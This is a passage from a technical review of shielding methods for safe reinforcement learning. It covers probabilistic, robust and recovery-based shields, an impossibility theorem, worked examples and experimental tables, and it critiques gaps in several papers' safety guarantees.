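Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds for each step where the shield intervened, long enough for a car moving at 10 metres per second to travel 4 metres. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to help, but the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the horizon.

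Both versions also need a perfect deterministic model of the dynamics. In the two-room example, a model that predicts only the most likely outcome would predict that the risky action succeeds, so the shield would allow it. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the original method to random dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the given model with a learned one, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

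## Shields that allow a limited probability of failure

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to failure, however unlikely the failure is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a 2018 preprint that Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues developed into a 2020 conference paper, relaxes this rule to allow actions whose risk is small enough. However, the small risks of many allowed actions can add up to a large one.

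### A limit on each action

The calculation begins with $V_{\min}(s)$, the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 in a failure state, and dynamic programming computes it everywhere else. The risk of an action is the failure probability if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as possible:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

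Heck and colleagues describe two ways to set a threshold. The multiplicative shield of Jansen and colleagues allows an action if $\delta\,Q_{\min}(s,a)\le V_{\min}(s)$. With $\delta=0.5$, an action's risk may be at most twice $V_{\min}(s)$, the lowest achievable risk from state $s$. The additive shield allows an action if its risk exceeds $V_{\min}(s)$ by at most a tolerance $\delta$.

In the two-room example, $V_{\min}$ is 0 in both rooms and each risky action has a risk of 0.2. The multiplicative shield blocks both actions for any positive $\delta$, because no multiple of 0 reaches 0.2. The additive shield also blocks both if its tolerance is below 0.2, and the agent earns 0. With a tolerance of 0.2, it allows both, and the agent fails at twice the permitted rate. No tolerance allows only the risky action in B, because the two actions are equally risky.

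A shield can also evaluate action probabilities instead of single actions. With a tolerance of 0.1, it lets the agent take each risk half the time, which meets the budget exactly and earns 2.5. But this works only because the agent makes one decision per episode. If it made ten, each with a 0.05 probability of failure, it would fail in 40 per cent of episodes.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows how this happens. The agent can take or avoid a 10 per cent risk of failure, then a second one, and finally faces a 10 per cent risk that it can't avoid. Taking one optional risk and then playing safe fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With $\delta=0.5$, the multiplicative shield allows each optional risk because half of 0.19 is below the unavoidable 0.1. An agent that takes both fails with probability $1-0.9^3=0.271$, which exceeds a budget of 0.2, although taking only one would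 stay within it. The shield evaluates each action as if the agent will play safe afterwards, but doesn't require it to do so.

### A toolkit and its tests

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes threshold shields and connects them to standard learning software. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most the threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

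Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, which is true of each action's risk but not of the failure probability over a whole episode. In the example with three successive risks, a shield with a threshold of 0.2 allows both optional risks, and the agent fails with probability 0.271. The user can also limit the risk calculation to a fixed number of steps, such as the 15 in one of Pranger and Könighofer's code samples. A failure 16 steps away then doesn't count until the agent is one step closer, when it may be too late to avoid.

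They tested the library on two small grid worlds and averaged the results over five training runs. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slips with probability 0.1 in the direction a tile tilts. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times, as expected with a positive threshold. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout training.

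In the second grid world, another character patrols the grid and tries to catch the agent. In the shield's model, this opponent always makes the move that is worst for the agent, and the threshold is 0, so this is a classical shield. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent was still being caught at the end and received little reward.

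The library generates the shield's model from the same definition as the grid world, so the two always agree. The tests therefore don't show how the shields perform with an inaccurate model. The software also has to list every state of the model individually, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces.

### Why no shield can guarantee both

A better threshold cannot solve the problem. Heck and colleagues consider any shield that receives the agent's history and its proposed action probabilities, and returns the probabilities to use. The shield may use everything that has happened, including the agent's earlier action probabilities, but it has no information about what the agent would have done in situations it didn't reach. The researchers require the shield to make every policy safe and to leave every policy that is already safe unchanged.

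Suppose a shield for the two-room example has both guarantees. The proof compares three policies:

1. Taking the risk only in A fails with probability 0.1, so this policy is safe. The shield must therefore allow the risky action in A.
2. Taking the risk only in B is also safe, so the shield must allow the risky action in B.
3. A third policy takes the risk in both rooms. When it enters A, the shield receives the same history and proposal as from the first policy, so it allows the action. When it enters B, the same is true of the second policy.

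The third policy therefore passes through the shield unchanged and fails with probability 0.2. This contradicts the safety guarantee, so no such shield exists. More computing power would not help, because the missing information is about a room the agent did not enter.

Heck and colleagues' example uses actions that are certain to fail and a budget of 0.5. They then extend the result to every budget between 0 and 1, which requires only an extra random step at the start. For a budget of 0.01, the agent fails immediately with probability 0.005, enters the example with probability 0.01, and otherwise finishes safely. If it fails with probability $p$ inside the example, its total failure probability is $0.005+0.01p$, which is within the budget exactly when $p\le0.5$.

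The theorem still allows both guarantees in some environments. For instance, if only room B had a risky action, a shield could limit how often the agent takes it without having to consider room A.

### Assuming the best or the worst elsewhere

A shield that has to decide in room A must make some assumption about room B. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It adds up the extra risk along the path it did take. Let $h_k$ be the history up to step $k$ and $\pi_k$ the action probabilities at that step. The shield allows the current proposal if

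$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,\pi_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big]\le d_0-V_{\min}(s_0)$$

where $Q_{\min}(s_k,\pi_k)$ is the average risk of the actions under $\pi_k$. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

In room A, the risky action contributes ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, exactly the budget, so the shield allows it. The shield allows the risky action in B by the same calculation, so an agent that takes the risky action in whichever room it enters fails with probability 0.2. If there were instead ten equally likely rooms, each containing an action that is certain to fail, every such action would contribute 0.1. The optimistic shield would allow all ten, and the agent could fail in every episode despite a budget of 0.1.

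The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. With $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ for the highest failure probabilities, it allows a proposal if the agent's choices along the path have made it safe enough compared with the worst policy:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\big[V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,\pi_k)\big]\ge V_{\max}(s_0)-d_0$$

The worst policy in the two rooms fails with probability 0.2, so the sum must reach 0.1. If the agent takes the risk in A half the time, the sum is ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05. It reaches 0.1 only if the agent always takes the safe action there. The shield therefore never lets the agent take either risk, and the agent earns 0. With a budget of 0.15, the shield would let the agent take each risk half the time, and the agent would fail with probability 0.1, still well below the budget.

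The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy. It also gives a weak safety guarantee, since it blocks a choice once no safe policy could have made all the choices so far. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe. It also gives a weak guarantee against changing safe policies, since it intervenes only while an unsafe policy could have made all the choices so far. With a budget of 0, both are equivalent to the classical shield.

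### Fixing a split between the rooms

Between these extremes are shields that decide in advance how to share the budget. In the two-room example, a shield can allow the risk in A with probability at most $p$ and the risk in B with probability at most $1-p$. The total failure probability is then at most

$$\tfrac12\times0.2\,p+\tfrac12\times0.2\,(1-p)=0.1$$

Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. Every $p$ from 0 to 1 gives a saturated shield here. The agent's highest possible reward is $3-p$, which ranges from 2 to 3. A saturated shield can thus reduce this reward by a third, because saturation depends only on which policies the shield allows, not on their rewards.

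A saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every budget that some policy can meet. The general proof doesn't show how to construct one, but a linear program can compute one if the agent can never return to an earlier state.

For other cases, Heck and colleagues build a safe shield step by step from a log of the agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. For each choice in the log, they calculate the highest failure probability that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice after the same history. If this probability is within the budget, they add the choice. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one.

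The order of the log affects how much the agent can earn. If the log begins with the risky action in A, that action uses the whole budget and the shield can never add the risky action in B. The agent can then earn at most 2, whereas it can earn 3 if B comes first. Safe policy iteration had the same problem when its linear program assigned the auxiliary cost to the wrong room.

The shield can also learn online, starting without a log and updating after each episode. Suppose an agent always proposes the risky action. The shield blocks the action in the first episode, then allows it in the room that the agent entered. The agent's reward in later episodes therefore depends on which room it happened to enter in the first episode.

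Updating during an episode would be faster but unsafe. An agent that entered room A or room B would immediately get permission to take the risk there. Each update looks safe on its own path, but the resulting policy takes the risk in both rooms.

### How much the safe shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem in which the battery must not run out, and two drone deliveries. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. Each environment had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that preferred safe actions, and one that acted at random.

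The table shows the failure probability in per cent for selected cases and, in brackets, the percentage of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The last column is for the shield built from a log.

| Environment and agent | Budget | No shield | Additive | Optimistic | Classical | From a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10 | 12.5 | 0 (2) | 10.1 (21) | 0 (2) | 10.0 (20) |
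| Power management, greedy | 5 | 47.9 | 47.9 (100) | 16.1 (100) | 0 (77) | 5.0 (85) |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 20 | 24.0 | 24.0 (100) | 24.2 (100) | 0 (21) | 20.0 (66) |
| Smaller drone task, random | 5 | 96.2 | 5.2 (84) | 26.9 (100) | 0 (72) | 0 (72) |
| Larger drone task, greedy | 20 | 91.2 | 13.9 (92) | 58.6 (97) | 0 (16) | 20.0 (74) |
| Larger drone task, random | 5 | 100 | 10.1 (76) | 78.2 (100) | 0 (76) | 5.0 (77) |

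The shields built from logs stayed within the budget in every case, as the theory guarantees, and often used all of it. The additive shield often had no effect or behaved like the classical one. In a few cases, such as the greedy agent in the larger drone task, it happened to meet the budget while allowing more than the shields built from logs did. The optimistic shield exceeded the budget by a wide margin in several cases. The pessimistic shield hardly differed from the classical one. The multiplicative shield behaved exactly like the classical one because a failure probability of 0 was achievable in every environment.

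These results measure how many choices a shield allows, which is only a rough guide to reward. In the two rooms, a shield that allows only the risk in A permits the same share of choices as one that allows only the risk in B, but the agent earns a reward of 2 with one shield and 3 with the other.

The shields also need a lot of data. Each log contained a million steps (20,000 episodes of 50 steps) by the agent that the shield would later supervise. In most cases, the shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. But for the random agent in the smaller drone task, even the full million steps gave no measurable improvement over the classical shield. A random agent rarely repeats a long history exactly, so most of what it does is missing from the log. An agent that is still learning could cause a similar problem, because its action probabilities keep changing.

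One remedy is a memoryless shield, which decides by the current state alone. In the smaller drone task with a budget of 20 per cent, it allowed 81 per cent of the random agent's choices, compared with 72 per cent for the shield with memory. With the greedy agent in the larger task, however, it allowed only 16 per cent, while the shield with memory allowed 74 per cent.

Computing time was less of a problem. The online shield averaged less than 4 milliseconds per decision, even in 200-step episodes, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

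### Letting the agent declare its risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent learn how to split the budget instead of fixing the split before training. With their shield, the state includes the remaining budget, which they call the safety level, as in the constrained Bellman equation described earlier. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities and a safety level for each possible next state.

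To find how low these levels can go, the shield first computes an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the lowest achievable failure probability $V_{\min}(s)$. Ordinary value iteration starts from 0 and approaches $V_{\min}$ from below, so its estimates can be too low. Suppose a robot is waiting for a lift. In each step it fails with probability 0.01, gets in safely with probability 0.09 and otherwise keeps waiting. Its true failure probability is 0.1, but after ten updates value iteration gives 0.065. A shield that relied on this value might accept a safety level of 0.07, which no policy could meet.

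Sound value iteration methods also provide an upper bound. Interval iteration, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, runs a second calculation that starts from 1. After 50 updates, the two calculations give 0.0995 and 0.1046 for the waiting robot, so the true value lies between them. States in which the agent can wait forever without risk need separate treatment, because the upper calculation could remain at 1 there.

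The bound must also satisfy

$$\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s')\le\beta(s)$$

in every state that is not a failure. This ensures that the agent always has an allowed choice, since it can take the action that attains the minimum and declare the levels $\beta(s')$.

An agent in state $s$ with safety level $q$ may then choose any action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and next levels $\alpha(s')$ that satisfy

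$$\sum_a\pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q,\qquad \beta(s')\le\alpha(s')\le1$$

A failure state always has level 1. In the two-room example, the agent can split its starting level of 0.1 into 0 for room A and 0.2 for room B, as in the constrained Bellman equation, and earn 3. It could also declare 0.1 for each room, but that earns only 2.5, so an agent trained by reinforcement learning has a reason to prefer the first split.

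By the safety theorem, an agent at level $q$ fails with probability at most $q$, whatever policy it follows within these rules. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. An agent that has not failed yet fails within zero steps with probability 0, which is at most $q$. If the bound holds for $n$ steps, then the probability of failing within $n+1$ steps is at most the average of the next levels, which the rule keeps at or below $q$. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps. The bound covers every policy the agent tries during training, including a random one.

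By the optimality theorem, if $\beta$ equals $V_{\min}$, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the budget, even if the latter uses the whole history. This holds because any safe policy can output its own failure probabilities as safety levels, and the shield then leaves it unchanged. If $\beta$ is only an approximation, the reward approaches this optimum as $\beta$ approaches $V_{\min}$, provided that some policy fails with a probability strictly below the budget. The waiting robot shows why this condition matters, since with a budget of exactly 0.1, an upper bound of 0.1046 is too high for the shield to start.

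This approach assumes that the dynamics relevant to safety are known. The agent also has more to learn, because it must choose a level for each possible next state as well as an action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this can slow learning, although their shielded agents remained safe during training and converged in all their test environments.

### Why the impossibility result does not apply

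The impossibility proof relied on the shield receiving the same information from different policies. Safety levels let the shield distinguish them. Before the agent enters either room, a policy that takes the risk only in A gives the shield levels of 0.2 for A and 0 for B, while a policy that takes it only in B gives the reverse. The shield can therefore leave both policies unchanged.

A policy that takes both risks would have to declare 0.2 for each room. Their average, 0.2, exceeds the starting level of 0.1, so the shield rejects the declaration at the start. If the policy instead declares a smaller level for one room, the shield restricts its risk in that room.

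The theorem of Heck and colleagues still holds, because it applies to shields that receive only actions or action probabilities. The additional declaration gives the shield information about what the agent may do in the room it doesn't enter. If an existing policy outputs only actions, someone must first work out suitable safety levels for it, and poor levels will make the shield block choices that were part of a safe policy.

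### Safety levels are Lyapunov limits

Safe policy iteration and this shield use the same inequality. To see this, suppose the agent always declares the same level $q(s)$ for a given state. The shield's condition is then

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q(s)$$

Let $F$ be the set of failure states, where $q=1$. Separating these from the other next states gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'\in F}P(s'\mid s,a)+\sum_{s'\notin F}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\Big]\le q(s)$$

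The first sum in the brackets is the probability that the action leads directly to failure. If the first failure costs 1 and ends the episode, this is the expected constraint cost $d(s,a)$. Chow and colleagues set their Lyapunov function $L$ to 0 once the episode has ended, so failure states add nothing more. Writing $L(s)$ for $q(s)$ in all other states therefore gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big]\le L(s)$$

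This condition is equivalent to the Lyapunov condition in safe policy iteration. The only difference is that the shield assigns a value of 1 to failure, while safe policy iteration assigns a cost of 1 to the step that leads to it.

| State | Safety level | Left-hand side of the Lyapunov condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Room A, safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Room B, risky action | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 |

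The levels 0.1, 0 and 0.2 equal the limits of the best Lyapunov function for this example, which also allowed a reward of 3. The bound $\beta$ is also a Lyapunov function, for the policy that always takes the action with the lowest average $\beta$ at the next state. This bound corresponds to the baseline's expected cost, from which safe policy iteration starts.

Safe policy iteration distributes the unused budget without considering reward, whereas the shielded agent chooses its levels to increase reward, so it can find the split that earns a reward of 3.

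Safety levels can also depend on how the agent reached a state. If a safe route and a dangerous route lead to the same room, the agent can arrive with a level of 0.2 by one and 0 by the other. The Lyapunov function of safe policy iteration has only one limit for that room. Making this limit depend on the route would require adding the remaining budget to the state.

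## What remains guaranteed when the dynamics must be learned

A shield's bound on the agent's failure probability is guaranteed only if the shield uses the right transition probabilities. These are usually estimates, and a small error per step can grow large over a task. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.002, but the estimate is 0.001. If the agent takes the action 100 times, the calculated failure probability is $1-0.999^{100}=0.095$, just under the allowed 0.1, but the real one is $1-0.998^{100}=0.181$.

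More data can expose the error, but rare failures take many trials to detect. After 1,000 trials of this action, there is still a 14 per cent chance of having seen no failure. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.001.

An agent that knows nothing about an action can only find out that it is dangerous by trying it. Every safety guarantee for unknown dynamics therefore requires some prior knowledge, such as data from a simulator, a controller that engineers already trust, or a small region known to be safe. Without such knowledge, the agent must be allowed some failures while it learns.

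### A shield for every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from simulator data. They extend the exact probabilistic shield, in which the agent declares a safety level for each possible next state. In place of a single transition probability, each action now has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible ones, and the shield plans for the worst member of the set. An MDP with such sets is a robust MDP. The shield's upper bound $\beta$ on the lowest achievable failure probability must satisfy

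$$\min_a\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s')\le\beta(s)$$

in every state that is not a failure. Value iteration with the extra maximum computes it. An agent at safety level $q$ may then choose any action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and next levels $\alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')$ for which

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\alpha(s')\le q$$

To build the sets, the method samples transitions for each state and action and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with a chosen confidence at any sample size. Suppose the risky action in room B fails in 20 per cent of the samples, and the agent is known to enter each room half the time. With a budget of 0.1, the agent can give room B a level of 0.2. The shield divides that level by the upper end of the 95 per cent interval to find how often it can allow the risky action.

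| Samples | Highest plausible failure probability | Allowed probability of the risk in B | Expected reward | Real failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 2.06 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.226 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.208 | 0.96 | 2.88 | 0.096 |

With few samples the agent is much safer than it has to be and earns much less than the optimum of 3.

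In a larger problem, all the intervals must contain their true values simultaneously. If there are $\psi$ transitions and each interval misses its true value with probability $\tau$, the probability that at least one misses is at most $\psi\tau$. Chow and colleagues' 25-by-25 grid has up to 10,000 transitions, so guaranteeing 95 per cent overall confidence by this bound requires $\tau=0.000005$. Keeping the intervals the same width then requires more than five times as many samples as at $\tau=0.05$.

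Counting also can't prove that a transition is impossible, because an outcome that has never occurred may just be rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If an action has led to the same cell every time and the minimum is 0.05, 72 samples are enough to rule out a second outcome at the 95 per cent level. If the minimum is 0.001, it takes about 3,700 samples.

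The shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows stays within the budget under every model in the sets. If $\beta$ is exact, the shield is also optimal for the robust MDP, because it does not reduce the reward of any policy that is safe under all those models. The safety guarantee holds in the real environment when the sets contain the true dynamics, so it holds there with the stated confidence, such as 95 per cent.

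The guarantee about reward in the real environment is much weaker. It depends on the largest distance $\eta$ between the true probabilities and any in the sets, and over $T$ steps these errors can add up to $T\eta$. It also depends on the margin $\kappa$ by which some policy stays below the budget in all the models. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.05$, an $\eta$ of 0.01 makes the bound useless, and even an $\eta$ of 0.00001 allows a loss of about 18 per cent of the highest possible return.

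In practice the loss was smaller. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a *Pac-Man* game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety probability throughout. With many samples, their rewards came close to those of a shield that knew the true dynamics. With too few, as in the slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the sets were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three training runs. Because 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation probability of 6 per cent, the main support for the robust shield is its proof.

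The guarantee applies only after the method has collected its data. To do that, it samples every action in every state without a shield, including actions that lead straight into a bomb. On the 25-by-25 grid, 20,000 samples for each of the 2,500 state-action pairs would make 50 million transitions. This sampling harms nobody in a simulator, but it would be the most dangerous phase on a real robot. If the simulator differs from the real robot, the 95 per cent confidence applies only to the simulator.

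### Falling back on a trusted controller

A robot without an accurate simulator may still have a simple controller that can keep it safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* starts with such a backup controller and a region that the robot never leaves while using it, whatever disturbances occur. The method learns the rest of the dynamics from experience using a Gaussian process, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did.

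Like Bastani's shield, this one checks whether the backup controller could still recover after the learner's action, here within $N$ steps. It predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step rather than simulating a single path, and the ellipsoids are larger where data are scarce. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted area and the last one lies within the trusted region.

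Suppose a car must stay within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane, and the risk tolerance for this step is 0.00001, which corresponds to 4.26 standard deviations. If the model predicts a position 0.66 metres from the centre with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the upper bound is 0.87 metres and the prediction passes. If the standard deviation is 0.06 metres, the upper bound is 0.92 metres and the backup controller takes over. The method does not need to simulate thousands of random paths, which would be a slow way to measure such a small risk.

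If the tolerances for all steps add up to $\epsilon$, the failure probability for the episode is at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated and that its errors are close to Gaussian. The uncertainty is least likely to be well calibrated at the start, when the robot has hardly any data, and the experiments had some violations early in training. Calculating the trusted region also requires a model of the dynamics.

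By the end of training, the method had no violations on any of ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs each, while CPO had violations on eight. On a mountain-car task, the new shield earned 91.3, compared with 85.1 for Bastani's original shield, which was given an exact model and no noise. But on a task that rewarded a cart for moving while it balanced a pole, the new shield earned only 30.7, compared with 65.1 for the dynamic shield by Banerjee and colleagues.

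In the hardest task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward. The shield kept the robot upright, which earned the full survival reward of 1,000, but it overrode the learned policy at every step. The trusted region was too small for hopping, and finding a larger one for a robot that repeatedly leaves and hits the ground is an unsolved problem.

### Learning the backup policy too

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, who also developed the Gaussian-process shield, no longer require a ready-made controller. Their agent trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to make failure as unlikely as possible. Let $Q_b(s,a)$ be the failure probability if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the backup policy. At step $t$, the shield allows $a$ only if $Q_b(s,a)<\epsilon_t$, where the thresholds for all steps add up to at most the budget $\epsilon$. One possible choice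 is

$$\epsilon_t=\frac{6\epsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2}$$

which assigns 61 per cent of the budget to the first step and 0.6 per cent to the tenth.

The task policy must learn not to keep proposing actions that the shield blocks. Its Bellman operator therefore gives them a value of zero:

$$(BQ)(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]&\text{if }Q_b(s,a)<\epsilon_t\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

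Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this operator is a contraction if $\gamma<1$, rewards are bounded and nonnegative, and the backup policy is already as safe as possible. Blocked actions have value zero regardless of the current value estimate, and the usual contraction argument applies to allowed actions. Repeated updates therefore lead to the best policy that the thresholds permit.

Rewards must be non-negative so that 0, the value given to blocked actions, is the lowest possible value. If each move had a reward of -1, as on Chow and colleagues' grid, a blocked action could have a higher value than any allowed one. The thresholds also change with time, but the value table doesn't include the time step. The same action in the same state may be allowed at step 2 and blocked at step 50, so giving it a single value makes sense only if the threshold is constant or the state includes the time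 step.

The best policy under the thresholds can earn much less than the best policy within the budget. In the two rooms, both risky actions have $Q_b=0.2$. No threshold can exceed the budget of 0.1, so the shield blocks both actions and the agent earns 0 instead of 3.

The safety theorem also has a gap. It states that the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$ if the thresholds add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy's failure probability from the start state is below $\epsilon$. Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the agent enters room A or room B with probability ½ each. Every action in A fails with probability 0.18, while B has a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.09. The backup policy takes the safe action in B, so it fails with probability ½ × 0.18 = 0.09, which satisfies the theorem's condition. If the whole budget goes to the step in the room, the shield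 also allows the risky action in B. An agent that takes it fails with probability ½ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.135, which exceeds $\epsilon$.

The proof counts the risk of the task policy's actions but leaves out the risk that the agent runs while the backup policy is in charge. Counting both gives a bound that does hold. Let $V_b(s)$ be the backup policy's failure probability from state $s$. It stays level on average while the backup policy acts, and each action of the task policy raises it by less than $\epsilon_t$, so

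$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le V_b(s_0)+\sum_t\epsilon_t$$

This is a Lyapunov argument in which the function may rise a little at each step. The original theorem is correct if the backup policy never fails from the start state. Otherwise, a designer can subtract $V_b(s_0)$ from the budget before setting the thresholds.

How the agent obtains $Q_b$ depends on what it knows. In the exact mode, it knows the dynamics and calculates $Q_b$ before training, so the protection starts with the first action. In the model-based mode, it estimates the transition probabilities from its own experience, and in the model-free mode, it learns the failure probabilities directly. Both learning modes consider failures only within the next $H$ steps, assuming that any action whose risk exceeds the threshold will exceed it within that time. Suppose an action leads to a state with a failure risk of 0.001 at every later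 step. Failure is eventually certain, but its probability over 50 steps is only 4.9 per cent, so a shield with $H = 50$ and a threshold of 5 per cent would allow the action.

The model-based guarantee needs on the order of

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2|S|\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

visits to every pair of state and action, where $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error in the calculated risk and $\delta$ the chance that the estimate is worse than that. For the 25-by-25 grid with $H=20$, $\epsilon'=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 27 billion visits per pair, ignoring constant factors. The requirement includes the actions that the shield is supposed to block. The model-free guarantee applies only in the limit, once learning has converged. Neither learning mode protects an agent that starts with no data.

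Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with the exact probabilistic shield, which also knows the dynamics. The table gives the average return, with the measured safety probability in brackets.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG, exact mode | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.933 (0.978) |
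| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| Small *Pac-Man* | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

RECREG achieved higher returns on all four tasks, although in theory only the probabilistic shield can reach the optimum. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the extra choice of safety levels. Each method fell short of the required safety on one task by about the margin of error. The media-streaming returns are negative, so the convergence proof doesn't cover that task unless the learner first shifts its rewards.

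In the wider tests, with ten training runs per task, the learning modes reached the required safety by the end of training in almost all cases. The exceptions were mainly in the larger state spaces. These figures cover only the last 100 episodes, so they don't include earlier failures.

### Growing a safe region on one sample and testing it on another

A third kind of prior knowledge is a small set of states known to be safe. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use data to enlarge this set into a probabilistic invariant set, within which some policy can keep the agent for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

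They assume that the environment is a linear MDP. A known list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action, and every transition probability is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The chance of remaining safe after an action is then also a weighted sum, so the agent can estimate it by linear regression. To be cautious, the method subtracts a margin that grows where data are scarce:

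$$\ell(s,a)=\hat\theta^\top\phi(s,a)-b\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated weights, $\sigma$ measures the lack of relevant data and $b$ sets the level of confidence. The method works backwards from the last step to calculate a lower bound on the probability of staying in a candidate set. It removes the states whose bound is below $1-\epsilon$, then repeats the calculation with the smaller set until no more states are removed. The classical shield finds its winning region in much the same way.

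The resulting set was selected because it looked safe in these data, so the same data can't test it independently. If 20 unsafe sets each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore grow the set on one sample and evaluate it once on a fresh sample. If it passes, the shield uses it. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, an unsafe set passes with probability at most 5 per cent. Each further enlargement needs another fresh sample and adds another chance of error. After ten enlargements, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one set could be 40 per cent if the errors are independent.

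How much the certificate guarantees depends on the horizon $N$. Hashimoto and colleagues write out their learning algorithm for $N=1$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, an agent could then leave the set with probability 0.01 at every step, which gives a 63 per cent chance of leaving at least once in 100 steps. A longer horizon gives a stronger guarantee, but each action the shield allows is then safe only if suitable actions follow it, so the agent can't freely combine actions allowed at different steps.

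Collecting the test sample also raises a safety question. For the two samples to be independent, a policy fixed in advance must collect the second one without using the current shield. That policy could use the original shield, but then all the data would come from the original safe set, and the features would have to extrapolate to the states that the test is meant to check.

In the experiment, a car had to build up momentum in a valley to climb a hill without overshooting the permitted range on either side. With a deep Q-network, the shield raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another standard learning algorithm, the number of runs without violations also rose from 9 to 30, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, because the car has to drive close to the boundary to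 gain momentum.

These are good results on a small problem, but the theory doesn't fully explain them. The researchers tuned the safety margin instead of using the value from their proof. The car's motion is also deterministic, so its next state can change abruptly from inside a region to outside it. A weighted sum of 108 smooth features can't represent such a jump exactly.

### Counting violations while learning

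If some failures are acceptable during training, the agent can learn an unknown CMDP without a shield, and theory limits the total damage. Regret adds up the reward that the agent misses compared with the best safe policy $\pi^*$, and cumulative violation adds up the excess over the budget:

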